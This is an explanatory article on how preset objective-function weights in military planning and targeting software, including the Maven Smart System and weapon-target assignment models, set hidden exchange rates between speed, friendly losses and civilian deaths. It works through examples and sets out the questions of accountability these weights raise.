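# Objective-function weights in military planning software as preset value judgments

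## Planning software and the scores it gives to plans

Military planning software is any program that generates, scores or ranks military plans for a person to approve. Armed forces have used computer aids for decades to spot aircraft, allocate resources and estimate weapons' effects, and newer programs propose whole plans of attack. A program that ranks plans has to compare different kinds of results, such as minutes saved, aircraft lost and civilians harmed. Many designs weight each kind of result with a number that engineers or program staff may have chosen long before a commander sees a plan.

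The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, is a public example. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration given in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer. A few mouse clicks turned an object on the screen into a "detection", which moved into a workflow. The software then proposed courses of action, and the user looked for what Stanley called "the best asset to prosecute a target", selected one option and went straight on to the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the choice of asset in more detail. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other units able to carry out a given strike,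 and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer who takes the first entry is accepting the software's ranking.

Stanley's word "best" requires a standard for comparing assets. An asset can be best because it arrives soonest, because the enemy is least likely to shoot it down, or because its warhead is small enough to leave the house next door standing, and these are often different assets.

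### From the commander's aim to the ranked list

Staff officers compared plans by hand long before they had software for it, and the software largely follows their procedure. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for automating that procedure. Two of them work for South Korea's defense ministry and its defense research agency. They divide planning into mission analysis, development of courses of action (candidate plans for carrying out a mission), analysis of those courses, and decision.

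Mission analysis turns the commander's aim into requirements: what the force must achieve, by when, with which units and under which restrictions. Some restrictions enter the software as hard limits, which no plan may break. For example, if a rule bars any strike within 200 meters of a hospital, the program discards a plan that includes such a strike, whatever its score.

The program, or the staff working with it, then develops candidate plans and predicts how each would turn out. Some predictions need only a fixed formula. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. Other predictions need simulations or wargames, because the result depends on what the enemy does. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast of the enemy's plans carries through into one's own, so even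 a clear ranking of the candidates can be unreliable.

At this point the program has several plans and a set of expected results for each. The table below shows an invented example with three ways to strike one target. The civilian death figures are averages over many similar strikes, so 0.2 means about one death in every five strikes.

| Option | Time to strike | Distance | Fuel needed | Chance of destroying the target | Expected civilian deaths |
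|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket battery | 3 min | 60 km | none | 75% | 2 |
| Fighter jet | 6 min | 90 km | 900 kg | 85% | 1 |
| Armed drone | 12 min | 50 km | 30 kg | 90% | 0.2 |

In the table, the rocket battery is fastest, but the drone is closest, most likely to succeed and least harmful to bystanders. To rank these options, the program needs an objective function, the formula that turns a plan's expected results into the single score the software tries to maximize. Each thing the formula counts is a criterion, and each criterion has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts in the score. In the simplest formula, the program multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products. The next section works through this arithmetic.

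The choice of criteria strongly affects which plan scores best, even before anyone sets the weights. If the program counts only time, distance and fuel, the jet is worse than the rocket battery on all three, and no weights that favor speed, short distances and low fuel use can put it ahead. If the program also counts civilian deaths, the jet can score higher, depending on the weights, because it halves the expected deaths for three more minutes of waiting.

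Somebody also has to choose the default weights, which apply unless a user changes them. If a vendor delivers the program with a certain weight on civilian harm and no user changes it, the program uses that weight to rank every plan the unit considers. The ranked list doesn't show whether someone chose the default carefully or an engineer typed it in to get a test to run.

Park and colleagues describe the decision stage as the selection of the most effective plan to "achieve mission success while minimizing risks". Taken literally, those are two instructions, and the plan most likely to succeed will often not be the one with the least risk. Human officers can leave the phrase vague and argue about the case in front of them, but a program that must output one score needs a formula that settles how to weigh success against risk, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

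The program then displays the ranked plans, and an officer approves the top one, chooses a lower one or asks the staff for more. The screen may show the predicted results next to each plan or only the ranking, and this affects how much of the trade-off the officer can still judge.

Real programs depart from this sequence. Some apply fixed rules, and some use a language model that proposes a plan without a written formula, so the trade-off is still there but harder to find. The sequence is still useful because it shows where a judgment about what matters can enter.

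### How likely is a hit, and how much does a hit matter?

A plan's score combines predictions and weights. A prediction is an estimate of what will probably happen, for example that the rocket battery has a 75% chance of destroying the target. A weight represents how much that outcome matters compared with everything else. Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt a definition of decision support systems, which include planning software, as procedures for processing "data and judgements". In those terms, predictions belong with the data, while weights are judgments even when they are stored in the same configuration file and look just like the data.

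Engineers can fire rockets at a test range, count the hits and correct the 75% figure, but no such test can establish how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to spare one bystander. More data can improve the prediction of how many bystanders there will be without settling how much to give up to spare them.

A strike in the Iran war shows why factual errors and choices of weight need separate treatment. On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US campaign, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps had failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any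 part. Whatever the cause turns out to be, a wrong map is a factual error. Software working from that map would have predicted almost no civilian harm, so even a very large weight on civilian harm would hardly have changed the plan's score. But even with perfect maps and predictions, a program that gives civilian harm a weight of zero will ignore that harm when it ranks plans.

Public debate about military AI tends to focus on errors like the one at Minab, understandably, because they leave wreckage and a cause that investigators can identify. A weight that most people would reject leaves much less evidence. Every prediction can be correct and the strike can go as planned, and the only trace is that the software ranked a slower, less harmful option third.

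### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to have computers pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main contractor. The system now combines drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intelligence reports on one map-based screen. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Central Command's version had 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since.

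The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. Every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations, already used it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves, in October. The Coast Guard is now pursuing it too, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many users never plan a strike. The system also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according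 to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and Marines file routine situation reports through it.

The department has also moved to make Maven permanent. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to turn it into a program of record by the end of September. That status gives the system its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), published on November 24, still refers to a directive to bring Maven to that status, so it is unclear whether the department met its deadline. Either way, the budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires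 Network.

A setting applies every time someone uses the software, so its effect grows with use. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or roughly one every four minutes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Nobody has published how many of the strikes in Iran went through the ranking function. If even a small fraction did, one default would have shaped hundreds of choices, with far fewer staff officers to notice a pattern in them.

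### What the public knows about Maven's ranking

Accounts of the system describe two different rankings. Klare reports that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, a function he connects with the addition of Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. The department has since barred Anthropic from its work in a dispute over the uses of the model. The ranking in Stanley's demonstration applies once there is a target and concerns who should strike it and with what. Both rankings need a standard, and strategic importance is, if anything, harder to measure than time to strike.

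Public sources on the ranking of strike assets document only that an algorithm proposes and ranks candidates, and that a user in the demonstrations could compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The CSIS account gives no weights or formula. It calls the three items "operational constraints", but an outside observer can't tell whether these are criteria that raise or lower a score, hard limits that rule out an aircraft without enough fuel to get there and back, or figures displayed for the officer that the algorithm doesn't use.

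A demonstration also does not show which criteria the fielded system uses. Civilian harm and friendly losses are not among the three items CSIS names, but this does not mean the working system leaves them out. CSIS says that Maven's screen includes the constraints of friendly forces and the location of civilian populations, so the algorithm may well receive this information, though it is equally possible that only the officer does. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show the platform's full scope. The official also rejected many viewers' conclusion that AI was running the war.

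Outsiders have few ways to find out more. Pentagon spokespersons declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the system, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions back to the Pentagon. The secrecy has a real justification, since an enemy who knew the weights could work out which plan the software would favor. Because of this secrecy, much of the evidence in the following sections comes from published research designs, older planning tools, and trials such as the Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software proposed courses of action to battle managers.

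Three questions apply to every such system, including Maven. The first is who set the weights. In the order, Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability", yet in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm to Vincent who directs the Maven program, which now sits in the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office. The director may never have set or changed a weight, but without that name an outsider has no obvious place to start finding out who did. The second question is who can see the weights: the commander, the commander's legal adviser, or only the engineers who maintain the code. The third is whose choice it is when an officer approves the plan at the top of the list.

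## How a weight sets a rate of exchange between speed, losses and lives

Plans are often ranked by a weighted sum. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this the most commonly used model for decisions with several objectives. The US Army used such a model to value about 100 installations in its 2005 study of base closures, and several published military planning systems use one too.

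A plan's score is

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and Σ means that the program adds the products for all criteria. The weights sum to 1. The value vᵢ is the plan's result on that criterion, rescaled so that 0 stands for the worst result on the scale and 1 for the best. Rescaling puts minutes and deaths on a common scale so that the program can add them. The simplest way to rescale a result is to divide its distance from the worst end by the range, which is the distance between the two ends. On a time scale that runs from 60 minutes (worst) to 0 (best), a plan that takes 10 minutes gets (60 − 10) ÷ 60, or 0.83. Somebody therefore has to choose the ends of every scale as well as the weights.

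### Three plans with equal weights

The table below shows an invented example with three plans and four criteria. Aircraft losses and civilian deaths are again averages over many missions. The number after each arrow is the rescaled value.

| Criterion | Worst (0) | Best (1) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 min | 0 min | 10 → 0.83 | 25 → 0.58 | 60 → 0 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
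| Expected aircraft losses | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.85 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 5 | 0 | 3 → 0.40 | 0.5 → 0.90 | 0.1 → 0.98 |
| Score with equal weights | | | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

With four equal weights of 0.25, Plan A ranks first. It is the fastest plan and the most likely to succeed, but it kills an average of three civilians per mission, compared with 0.5 for Plan B.

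A score like 0.73 has meaning only within the comparison that produced it. In *Multi-Criteria Integer Programming Model for Route Planning in an Off-Road Combat Environment*, Betz, Herber and Niemann (2026) ran a route planner for military vehicles whose scores varied by five orders of magnitude, depending on the vehicle and the coefficients in the scoring formula. The exchange rates in the formula are more informative because they are in units an officer knows.

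To find them, work out how far one unit of each criterion moves the score. One more expected civilian death lowers the rescaled value by one fifth, since the range is 5, and the weight turns that into a drop of 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.05 in the score. One more expected aircraft loss costs 0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25. The second figure is 25 times the first, so in this formula one aircraft is worth 25 civilian deaths. In general, one unit of criterion i is worth this many units of criterion j:

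exchange rate = (wᵢ ÷ rangeᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ ÷ rangeⱼ)

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes the same quantity from the decision-maker's side, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another. The formula gives such a rate for every pair of criteria. With equal weights, one civilian death is worth 12 minutes, or ten percentage points of the chance of success.

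Every plan in the example has an expected loss of less than one aircraft, so the rate is easier to understand in percentage points. A rise of four percentage points in the chance of losing an aircraft counts as much as one expected civilian death. Some officers might defend that rate for a crewed aircraft deep in enemy territory, but few would defend it for a cheap drone. Nobody chose the rate in either case. The designer set all four weights to 0.25, which looks neutral, and the rate of 25 expected civilian deaths per aircraft followed from the scales.

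Published formulas allow the same calculation. At the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, built a program that tests thousands of ways to place a battalion's platoons against an advancing enemy. It measures both sides in "combat value", where 1.0 is a fully capable armored battalion. The program looks for the plan with the lowest total of the enemy combat value that survives and may break through, plus 0.2 times its own side's losses in combat value, minus 0.1 times the enemy's losses. Because the starting forces are the same for every plan, this total ranks plans the same way as 1.1 times the surviving enemy force minus 0.2 times one's own surviving force.

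Dividing 1.1 by 0.2 gives an exchange rate of 5.5. The program will therefore rank a plan that loses five more of its own platoons above one that doesn't, if this stops one more enemy platoon of equal combat value. At six platoons the ranking reverses. Schubert and colleagues list the three aims in order of priority, with breakthroughs first, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce a strict order. Large enough losses on a lower-priority aim will always outweigh a gain on a higher one, and the weights determine how large they must be. A commander defending the last bridge before a city might accept 5.5 to 1 and a commander fighting a delaying action might not, but the program would use the same two weights for both.

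### The same weights on a longer scale

Suppose a designer extends the civilian scale in the three-plan example to run from 0 to 20 deaths, perhaps because a plan in another mission exceeded the old maximum. All four weights stay at 0.25. One civilian death now moves the score by 0.25 ÷ 20 = 0.0125, while an aircraft still moves it by 1.25, so one aircraft is now worth 100 civilian deaths. The value of a civilian death falls from 12 minutes to 3 minutes.

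With equal weights, the longer scale only widens Plan A's lead, but with some other weights it changes the winner. If civilian deaths have a weight of 0.4 and each of the other criteria has 0.2, Plan B beats Plan A by 0.72 to 0.67 on the old scale, while Plan A beats Plan B by 0.85 to 0.75 on the longer one. An officer who accepts the top plan now accepts 2.5 more expected civilian deaths than before, and someone checking the weights would find no change.

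Decision analysts have warned for decades against choosing weights by importance alone. Parnell and Trainor collect a page of such warnings from textbooks, then add that many analysts, and their own students, still do it. They consider the question "how important is this criterion?" inadequately defined, because it leaves out how much of the criterion is at stake. In swing weighting, the method they recommend, people compare whole swings from the worst end of a scale to the best. In the example, they would judge whether it matters more to cut expected civilian deaths from 5 to 0 or expected aircraft losses from 0.2 to 0. Equal weights are right only for someone who finds those two improvements equally valuable. If the worst end of the civilian scale moves from 5 deaths to 20, the weight should change too, because people are then comparing a larger swing.

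UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of choosing a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, even though it sounds like the most important criterion, because it hardly helps to tell the cars apart.

People find it hard to adjust a weight to the range of its scale. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared ways of asking for weights. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range at all. They adjusted more under swing weighting and a method based on explicit trade-offs, but still less than the theory requires. The experiments did not involve military planners. Still, a designer who asks officers how much civilian harm matters compared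 with aircraft, and uses their answers as weights, may well get the same weights for a 5-death scale as for a 20-death scale, even though each death would then count four times as much on the 5-death scale.

Preset weights have a further problem when the program sets the scale for each criterion from the options it is comparing. The UK guidance sets scales this way, giving the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0. That works in a workshop where people choose the weights after they have seen the options, but a weight fixed months earlier can't reflect the range of the plans being compared.

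If the program takes the ends of each scale from the plans it is comparing, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. With half the weight on civilian deaths and the rest shared equally, Plan C scores 0.65, Plan B 0.63 and Plan A 0.50. Suppose a fourth plan is identical to Plan A except that it kills 20 civilians. Nobody would choose it, since Plan A is better on one criterion and equal on the rest. But it raises the top of the civilian scale from about 3 deaths to 20, so the difference between 3 deaths and 0.1 becomes a small part of the scale. Plan A then moves from last place to first, with a score of 0.93. A program that generates thousands of candidates will produce many plans like the fourth one, so designers need to fix the ends of the scale in advance or remove such plans before rescaling.

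Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, present a route planner for unmanned ground vehicles, and they loaded one of its routes into vehicle control software during a Portuguese Army field exercise. In one of the planner's modes, a single weight sets how much travel time and risk each count toward a route's score. Across a test area in Portugal, with all the weight on safety, the planner chose a 13-kilometer detour that took nearly 133 minutes and gave the vehicle a 36% chance of survival. With all the weight on time, it chose a direct route that took under 20 minutes and gave the vehicle practically zero chance of survival.

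Between those two ends the exchange rate isn't constant, because ARGUS counts risk through the logarithm of the survival probability. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 18% to 36%. One percentage point of survival is therefore worth about ten times as many minutes at 2% as at 20%. Using the logarithm makes technical sense because it turns a product of probabilities along the route into a sum that a search algorithm can handle. But it also builds in the value judgment that a small improvement matters more for a vehicle that will probably be lost, and a reader who looked only at the weight would miss this.

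### Switching points

If the exact weight on civilian deaths is open to dispute, the practical question is whether the dispute affects the choice of plan. Return to the original scales, raise the civilian weight w step by step from 0.25, and share the remainder equally among the other three criteria. On those three, Plan A's values average 0.844 and Plan B's 0.594. The two scores are

A: 0.844 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w

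B: 0.594 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w

Plan A scores 0.25 better on the other criteria and 0.50 worse on civilian deaths. The total scores are equal when 0.25 × (1 − w) = 0.50 × w, which gives w = 1/3. The same calculation for Plans B and C gives about 0.58. These are switching points, the weights at which the top-ranked plan changes.

| Weight on civilian deaths | Top plan | What one expected civilian death is worth |
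|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A | Less than 18 minutes |
| 0.33 to 0.58 | B | 18 to 50 minutes |
| Above 0.58 | C | More than 50 minutes |

The last column is easier to argue about than the first. Few people have an opinion on whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4, but an officer who knows why the strike is urgent may well have an opinion on whether saving 15 minutes is worth a bystander's life.

Comparing Plans A and B confirms the figure of 18 minutes. Plan B takes 15 minutes longer, is five percentage points less likely to succeed and loses an extra 0.08 of an aircraft. The weights on these three criteria remain equal, so the exchange rates among them stay fixed. At those rates, the lower chance of success is equivalent to 6 minutes and the extra aircraft losses to 24. The total is 45 minutes for 2.5 fewer deaths, or 18 minutes per death avoided. If the civilian scale runs to 20, the switching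 weight moves from one third to two thirds, but the switching rate is still 18 minutes per death. Designers who record exchange rates alongside weights would notice the kind of accident described above.

Within each band, arguing about the precise weight is pointless because the best plan stays the same. Someone who wants 0.35 and someone who wants 0.55 should both pick Plan B, even though their values differ considerably. Parnell and Trainor advise analysts to record disagreements that a group can't resolve and then test whether they affect the result, and they report that the preferred alternative often stays the same. At other times, a small change in weight alters the ranking. In a worked example about industrial policy in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, raising one weight from 50% to 60%, at the expense of two others, moves the second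 option ahead of the first by 83 points to 82.5.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to look for such reversals by calculating switching values, at least for the preferred option, and to present them with the results. A switching value is the value a key variable would need to reach for an option to stop being good value for money.

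A switching point depends on which criteria lose weight and on the predicted outcomes of each plan. If the additional weight on civilian deaths comes entirely from time, Plan C overtakes Plan B at about 0.35 instead of 0.58, because slowness is Plan C's main weakness. If Plan A's expected deaths were 2 instead of 3, Plan B would overtake it only at 0.45. A single threshold can therefore give false confidence. A range of thresholds under different assumptions shows the uncertainty better, though it is harder to read quickly.

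In some cases there is no switching point. Suppose a smaller warhead cut Plan A's expected civilian deaths from 3 to 0.05 and left its other results unchanged. Plan A would then be best on every criterion and would rank first under any set of positive weights, so the value placed on a life would not affect the choice.

### Compromises that no weights can select

When no plan is best on every criterion, it is useful to identify the Pareto front, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one criterion without doing worse on another. Plans A, B and C are all on it. Choosing a plan off the front is a mistake, because some other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

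If every weight in a weighted sum is positive, the plan with the best score is always on the Pareto front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states this theorem and explains why parts of the front can still be unreachable with any combination of weights.

A weighted sum can exclude a compromise plan whatever the weights are. In a small example, three plans are scored from 0 to 1 on speed and the protection of civilians. The fastest and most harmful plan scores (1, 0), the slowest and least harmful scores (0, 1), and a compromise scores (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the front, since no plan beats another on both criteria. If speed has a weight of w and protection has 1 − w, the first plan's total is w, the second's is 1 − w, and the compromise's is always 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the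 compromise never wins. As an officer moved the weight from speed to protection, the recommendation would jump from the fastest plan to the least harmful one, and the officer might reasonably conclude that there were no plans between them.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes this as a tendency of weighted sums toward extreme solutions and calls their use problematic when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance. Military planning often involves a limited number of separate options, such as different aircraft, and such sets commonly have gaps of this kind. Ceyhan (2026), who works on courier dispatch for a food-delivery company, also writes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums usually recover only some of the efficient solutions.

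A person who wants to avoid a terrible result on either criterion has a good reason to choose the compromise plan, (0.45, 0.45), but a weighted sum cannot express that preference. One argument is that this loses nothing of value, because tossing a coin between the two extreme plans would give 0.5 on each criterion on average, which beats the compromise on both. That argument has some force over thousands of courier deliveries, but a commander carries out one plan, once, so the people near the target experience one of the two extremes rather than the average.

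Other formulas can select the compromise. If the program scores each plan by its worst criterion, the compromise gets 0.45 and the two extremes get 0, so the compromise ranks first. Ceyhan notes that suitable formulas of a related type, which measure how close a plan comes to a set of target levels, can reach the entire front, but someone still has to choose the targets. The choice of formula thus limits which plans can rank first, before anyone sets the weights.

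### Equal weights in an Army training simulation

How much this matters in practice depends on how real planners behave. The most direct published test comes from a training simulation. *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors* (Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, 2023) describes US Army-funded software that plans for simulated units, such as the opposing force in an exercise. An earlier version of the planner optimized nine objectives with weights that the researchers had chosen by hand for the situation. The paper compares that approach with a new one that searches for the Pareto front.

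In the route test, one unit had to cross a grid of terrain squares to reach a goal. The planner had three objectives: keep the route short, spend time in terrain that offers cover and concealment, and stay in the corridor that the mission order assigned. The shortest route took 15 moves, and more than 1,000 different routes were equally short. Kewley and colleagues gave the three objectives equal weights and asked for the top 30 routes. All 30 were similar to the shortest route. The first meaningfully different route, which took 17 moves, ranked 987th.

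Kewley and colleagues found that a route's distance score correlated strongly with its total score. They attribute this to the fact that time spent in cover or in the corridor depends on total time, so the objectives were not independent. The top 30 routes all reflected one judgment about how far to walk for better cover, though an officer reading them would have seen what looked like a wide choice. A similar pattern appeared when the planner placed four units near an enemy position. Combinations with high weighted scores tended to put more firepower on the enemy and give the units less cover.

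The search for the Pareto front produced 30 substantively different routes, all of which Kewley and colleagues judged useful. Many offered a reasonable balance for the situation but had only middling scores under equal weights, so the older method would have passed over them. Kewley and colleagues also point out that choosing weights beforehand is circular, because experts adjust their priorities after they picture the results. A weight set in advance therefore leaves out part of how they decide.

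This evidence has limits. The test used a simplified map and three objectives. Variety was also a goal of the project, because trainees learn little from an opponent whose moves they can predict, whereas a commander with six minutes to decide may not want 30 different routes. In a simpler positioning test, the weighted method came closest to the ideal front, with its solutions lying exactly on it. The route test still shows that equal weights can unintentionally produce a very one-sided list, and that users cannot detect this from the list's length.

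In later work, Schubert and colleagues also found that many of their program's best plans looked alike. They argue that showing only the top plan leaves the decision-maker to accept or reject it, so they group similar plans and display the best of each group. In a scenario with seven platoons, this gave 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. The groups give an officer real alternatives for where to put the platoons, but they all use the same exchange rate of 5.5, because the program scored every plan with the same formula before sorting them.

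A Pareto front avoids that difficulty, but it inherits any error in the predictions and any gap in the list of criteria. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) plots the number of defending units against the predicted chance that the defense succeeds. It warns that a flaw in the model of losses can distort the whole curve and make a small force look safer than it is. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on management decisions, points out that a front computed without cost can discard a cheaper plan that managers would prefer once they counted cost. In the three-plan example, a front computed without civilian deaths would contain only Plan A.

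Computing time is the other obstacle. Soares and Grilo first tried algorithms that compute the full set of best trade-offs between travel time and risk on a map of about 46,000 points, but these were too slow to be useful in an operation. Their replacement finds one route at a time, the safest within a given travel-time limit. Raising that limit from 30 minutes to 40 increased the vehicle's predicted chance of survival from about 2% to 12%.

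## Preset trade-offs that are not called weights

The faster version of Soares and Grilo's route planner has no weight on risk, only a limit on travel time, but that limit still sets the trade-off between safety and speed. Other programs set trade-offs through target values, a priority order, a casualty cut-off or a table of rewards. In a planner built on a language model, the trade-off may not be written down anywhere.

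### Target values

Weapon-target assignment is the problem of deciding which weapons to fire at which targets. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a standard version, in which the program minimizes

Σ aᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such weapons fired at it. If the shots are independent, raising 1 − pᵢⱼ to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that all the weapons of type j fail. Multiplying these chances across weapon types, as the symbol ∏ indicates, gives the chance that the target survives. The sum is therefore the expected total value of the surviving targets, and the program finds the xᵢⱼ that minimize it with the weapons available.

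In air defense, the targets are incoming missiles. Suppose one is heading for an air base and another for a town, and the defenders have two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. The table gives the expected surviving value (lower is better) under each of the two sensible plans, with the town-bound missile valued at 1.

| Value of the air-base missile | One interceptor at each | Both at the air-base missile |
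|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.36 |

At a value of 3, each missile gets one interceptor. At a value of 4, both interceptors go to the air-base missile and none is fired at the one heading for the town. The chance that the air base is hit falls from 30% to 9%, while the chance that the town is hit rises from 30% to 100%. The allocation switches at a value of 70 ÷ 21, or about 3.3.

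Part of a target's value may rest on fact. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier step, threat assessment, which uses an object's type and behavior to estimate how likely it is to strike a protected site. How bad that strike would be is a separate value judgment, which is hard to see when a single number combines likelihood with importance.

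Papers also label aᵢ differently. Norkin calls it the cost of the target, Pytlak and colleagues call it the target value, and Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues call it a priority weight in *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026). In their proposed system, launchers coordinate without a central computer. Each has information only about its own weapons and the targets it can observe, apart from a list of target identifiers and values that all the launchers share. Any mistake or bias in that list would affect every launcher at once.

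Pytlak and colleagues report that recent methods can solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. No staff could discuss that many values during an attack, so somebody would probably have to write a rule beforehand that assigns them by type.

### When weapons have a price

Interceptors and missiles are expensive, and Norkin also gives a version that charges for each one fired:

Σ aᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ

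The new symbol, bⱼ, is the cost of firing one weapon of type j. Suppose a target has a value of 10 and each missile has a 70% chance of destroying it. The first missile removes 7 units of expected value, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63. If a missile costs 1 unit, the program assigns two and leaves the target a 9% chance of survival. If a missile costs 3, it assigns one and leaves a 30% chance. The missile's cost therefore determines how much risk from that target is acceptable.

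Mammadov and colleagues use the same two-part score and describe it as a weighted sum, but neither part has a visible coefficient. The units set the exchange rate between target value and missile cost. If target values were set assuming that a $1 million missile counts as 1, and someone later entered its cost in thousands of dollars, the program would count it as 1,000 and never fire at the target.

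Norkin points out that average value may be a poor guide when some targets must be hit with near certainty, and adds a hard limit on each such target's chance of survival. If the limit is 5% and each missile again has a 70% chance of destroying its target, two missiles leave a 9% chance of survival, so the program has to fire a third. The 5% limit is also a trade-off, because the program must fire that missile whatever else it could have hit.

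### What the formula leaves out

A criterion that is missing from the score has a weight of zero. For example, *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, a 2025 paper on fast search methods, uses a test problem with two objectives, minimizing surviving targets and minimizing weapons used, but no target values. Omitting those values is still a judgment about importance, because it gives every target the same value, so a cheap decoy counts as much as a ballistic missile.

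None of these four recent formulations includes civilian harm. Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage" by making operations more precise, but their score has no term for such damage. A program using this score would rate two bombs equally if they had the same cost and chance of success, even if one would also bring down the apartment building next door.

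The omission matters less in air defense, the setting that Norkin and Pytlak and colleagues have in mind, because a designer can account for civilians by giving a high value to any missile heading for a town. But the formula still has no term for people endangered by falling debris from an interception.

Designers can include civilians in the mathematics. *A targeting model that minimizes collateral damage* (Grotte, 1978) allocates weapons to achieve the targeting objectives with the least total damage to nearby nonmilitary facilities, and limits the damage allowed to each facility. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) presents an algorithm that achieves a required effect on each target while minimizing both collateral damage and force beyond what that effect requires. The recent papers concentrate on speed and scale,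 and may simply have adopted the classic formula.

Sometimes an omission is reasonable because another part of the process has dealt with the matter. In *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units*, Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2009) built a model to help US Navy planners decide which ship should launch each missile in a strike. Its eight objectives, drawn from interviews with strike coordinators, their commanding officers and senior naval officials, do not include civilian harm. But planners have already chosen the aim point and the overland route by the time they run the model, and the choice of ship will rarely change who is near the explosion. Giving civilian harm zero weight in this model is therefore harmless as long as someone considered civilians at the earlier stage.

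### A strict order of priorities

The Tomahawk model also shows how a program can rank its objectives instead of weighting them. It first minimizes the number of strike tasks left without a missile. Among the plans that tie on this count, it selects those that least disturb ships busy with other work, and it continues down the list to the eighth objective, the firepower left for another salvo.

When objectives are ranked in a strict order, no gain on a lower objective can justify even the smallest loss on a higher one. Newman and colleagues accept the criticism that this can rule out sensible trades, such as a slightly worse result on a high priority for a much better one lower down. To allow such trades, they let each higher objective fall short of its best value by a set fraction. Whoever chooses the fraction decides how much of a higher objective the program may give up to improve a lower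 one.

A weighted sum gives the same plans as a strict order of objectives if each weight is much larger than the next. The two methods agreed in all 35 of the paper's test problems.

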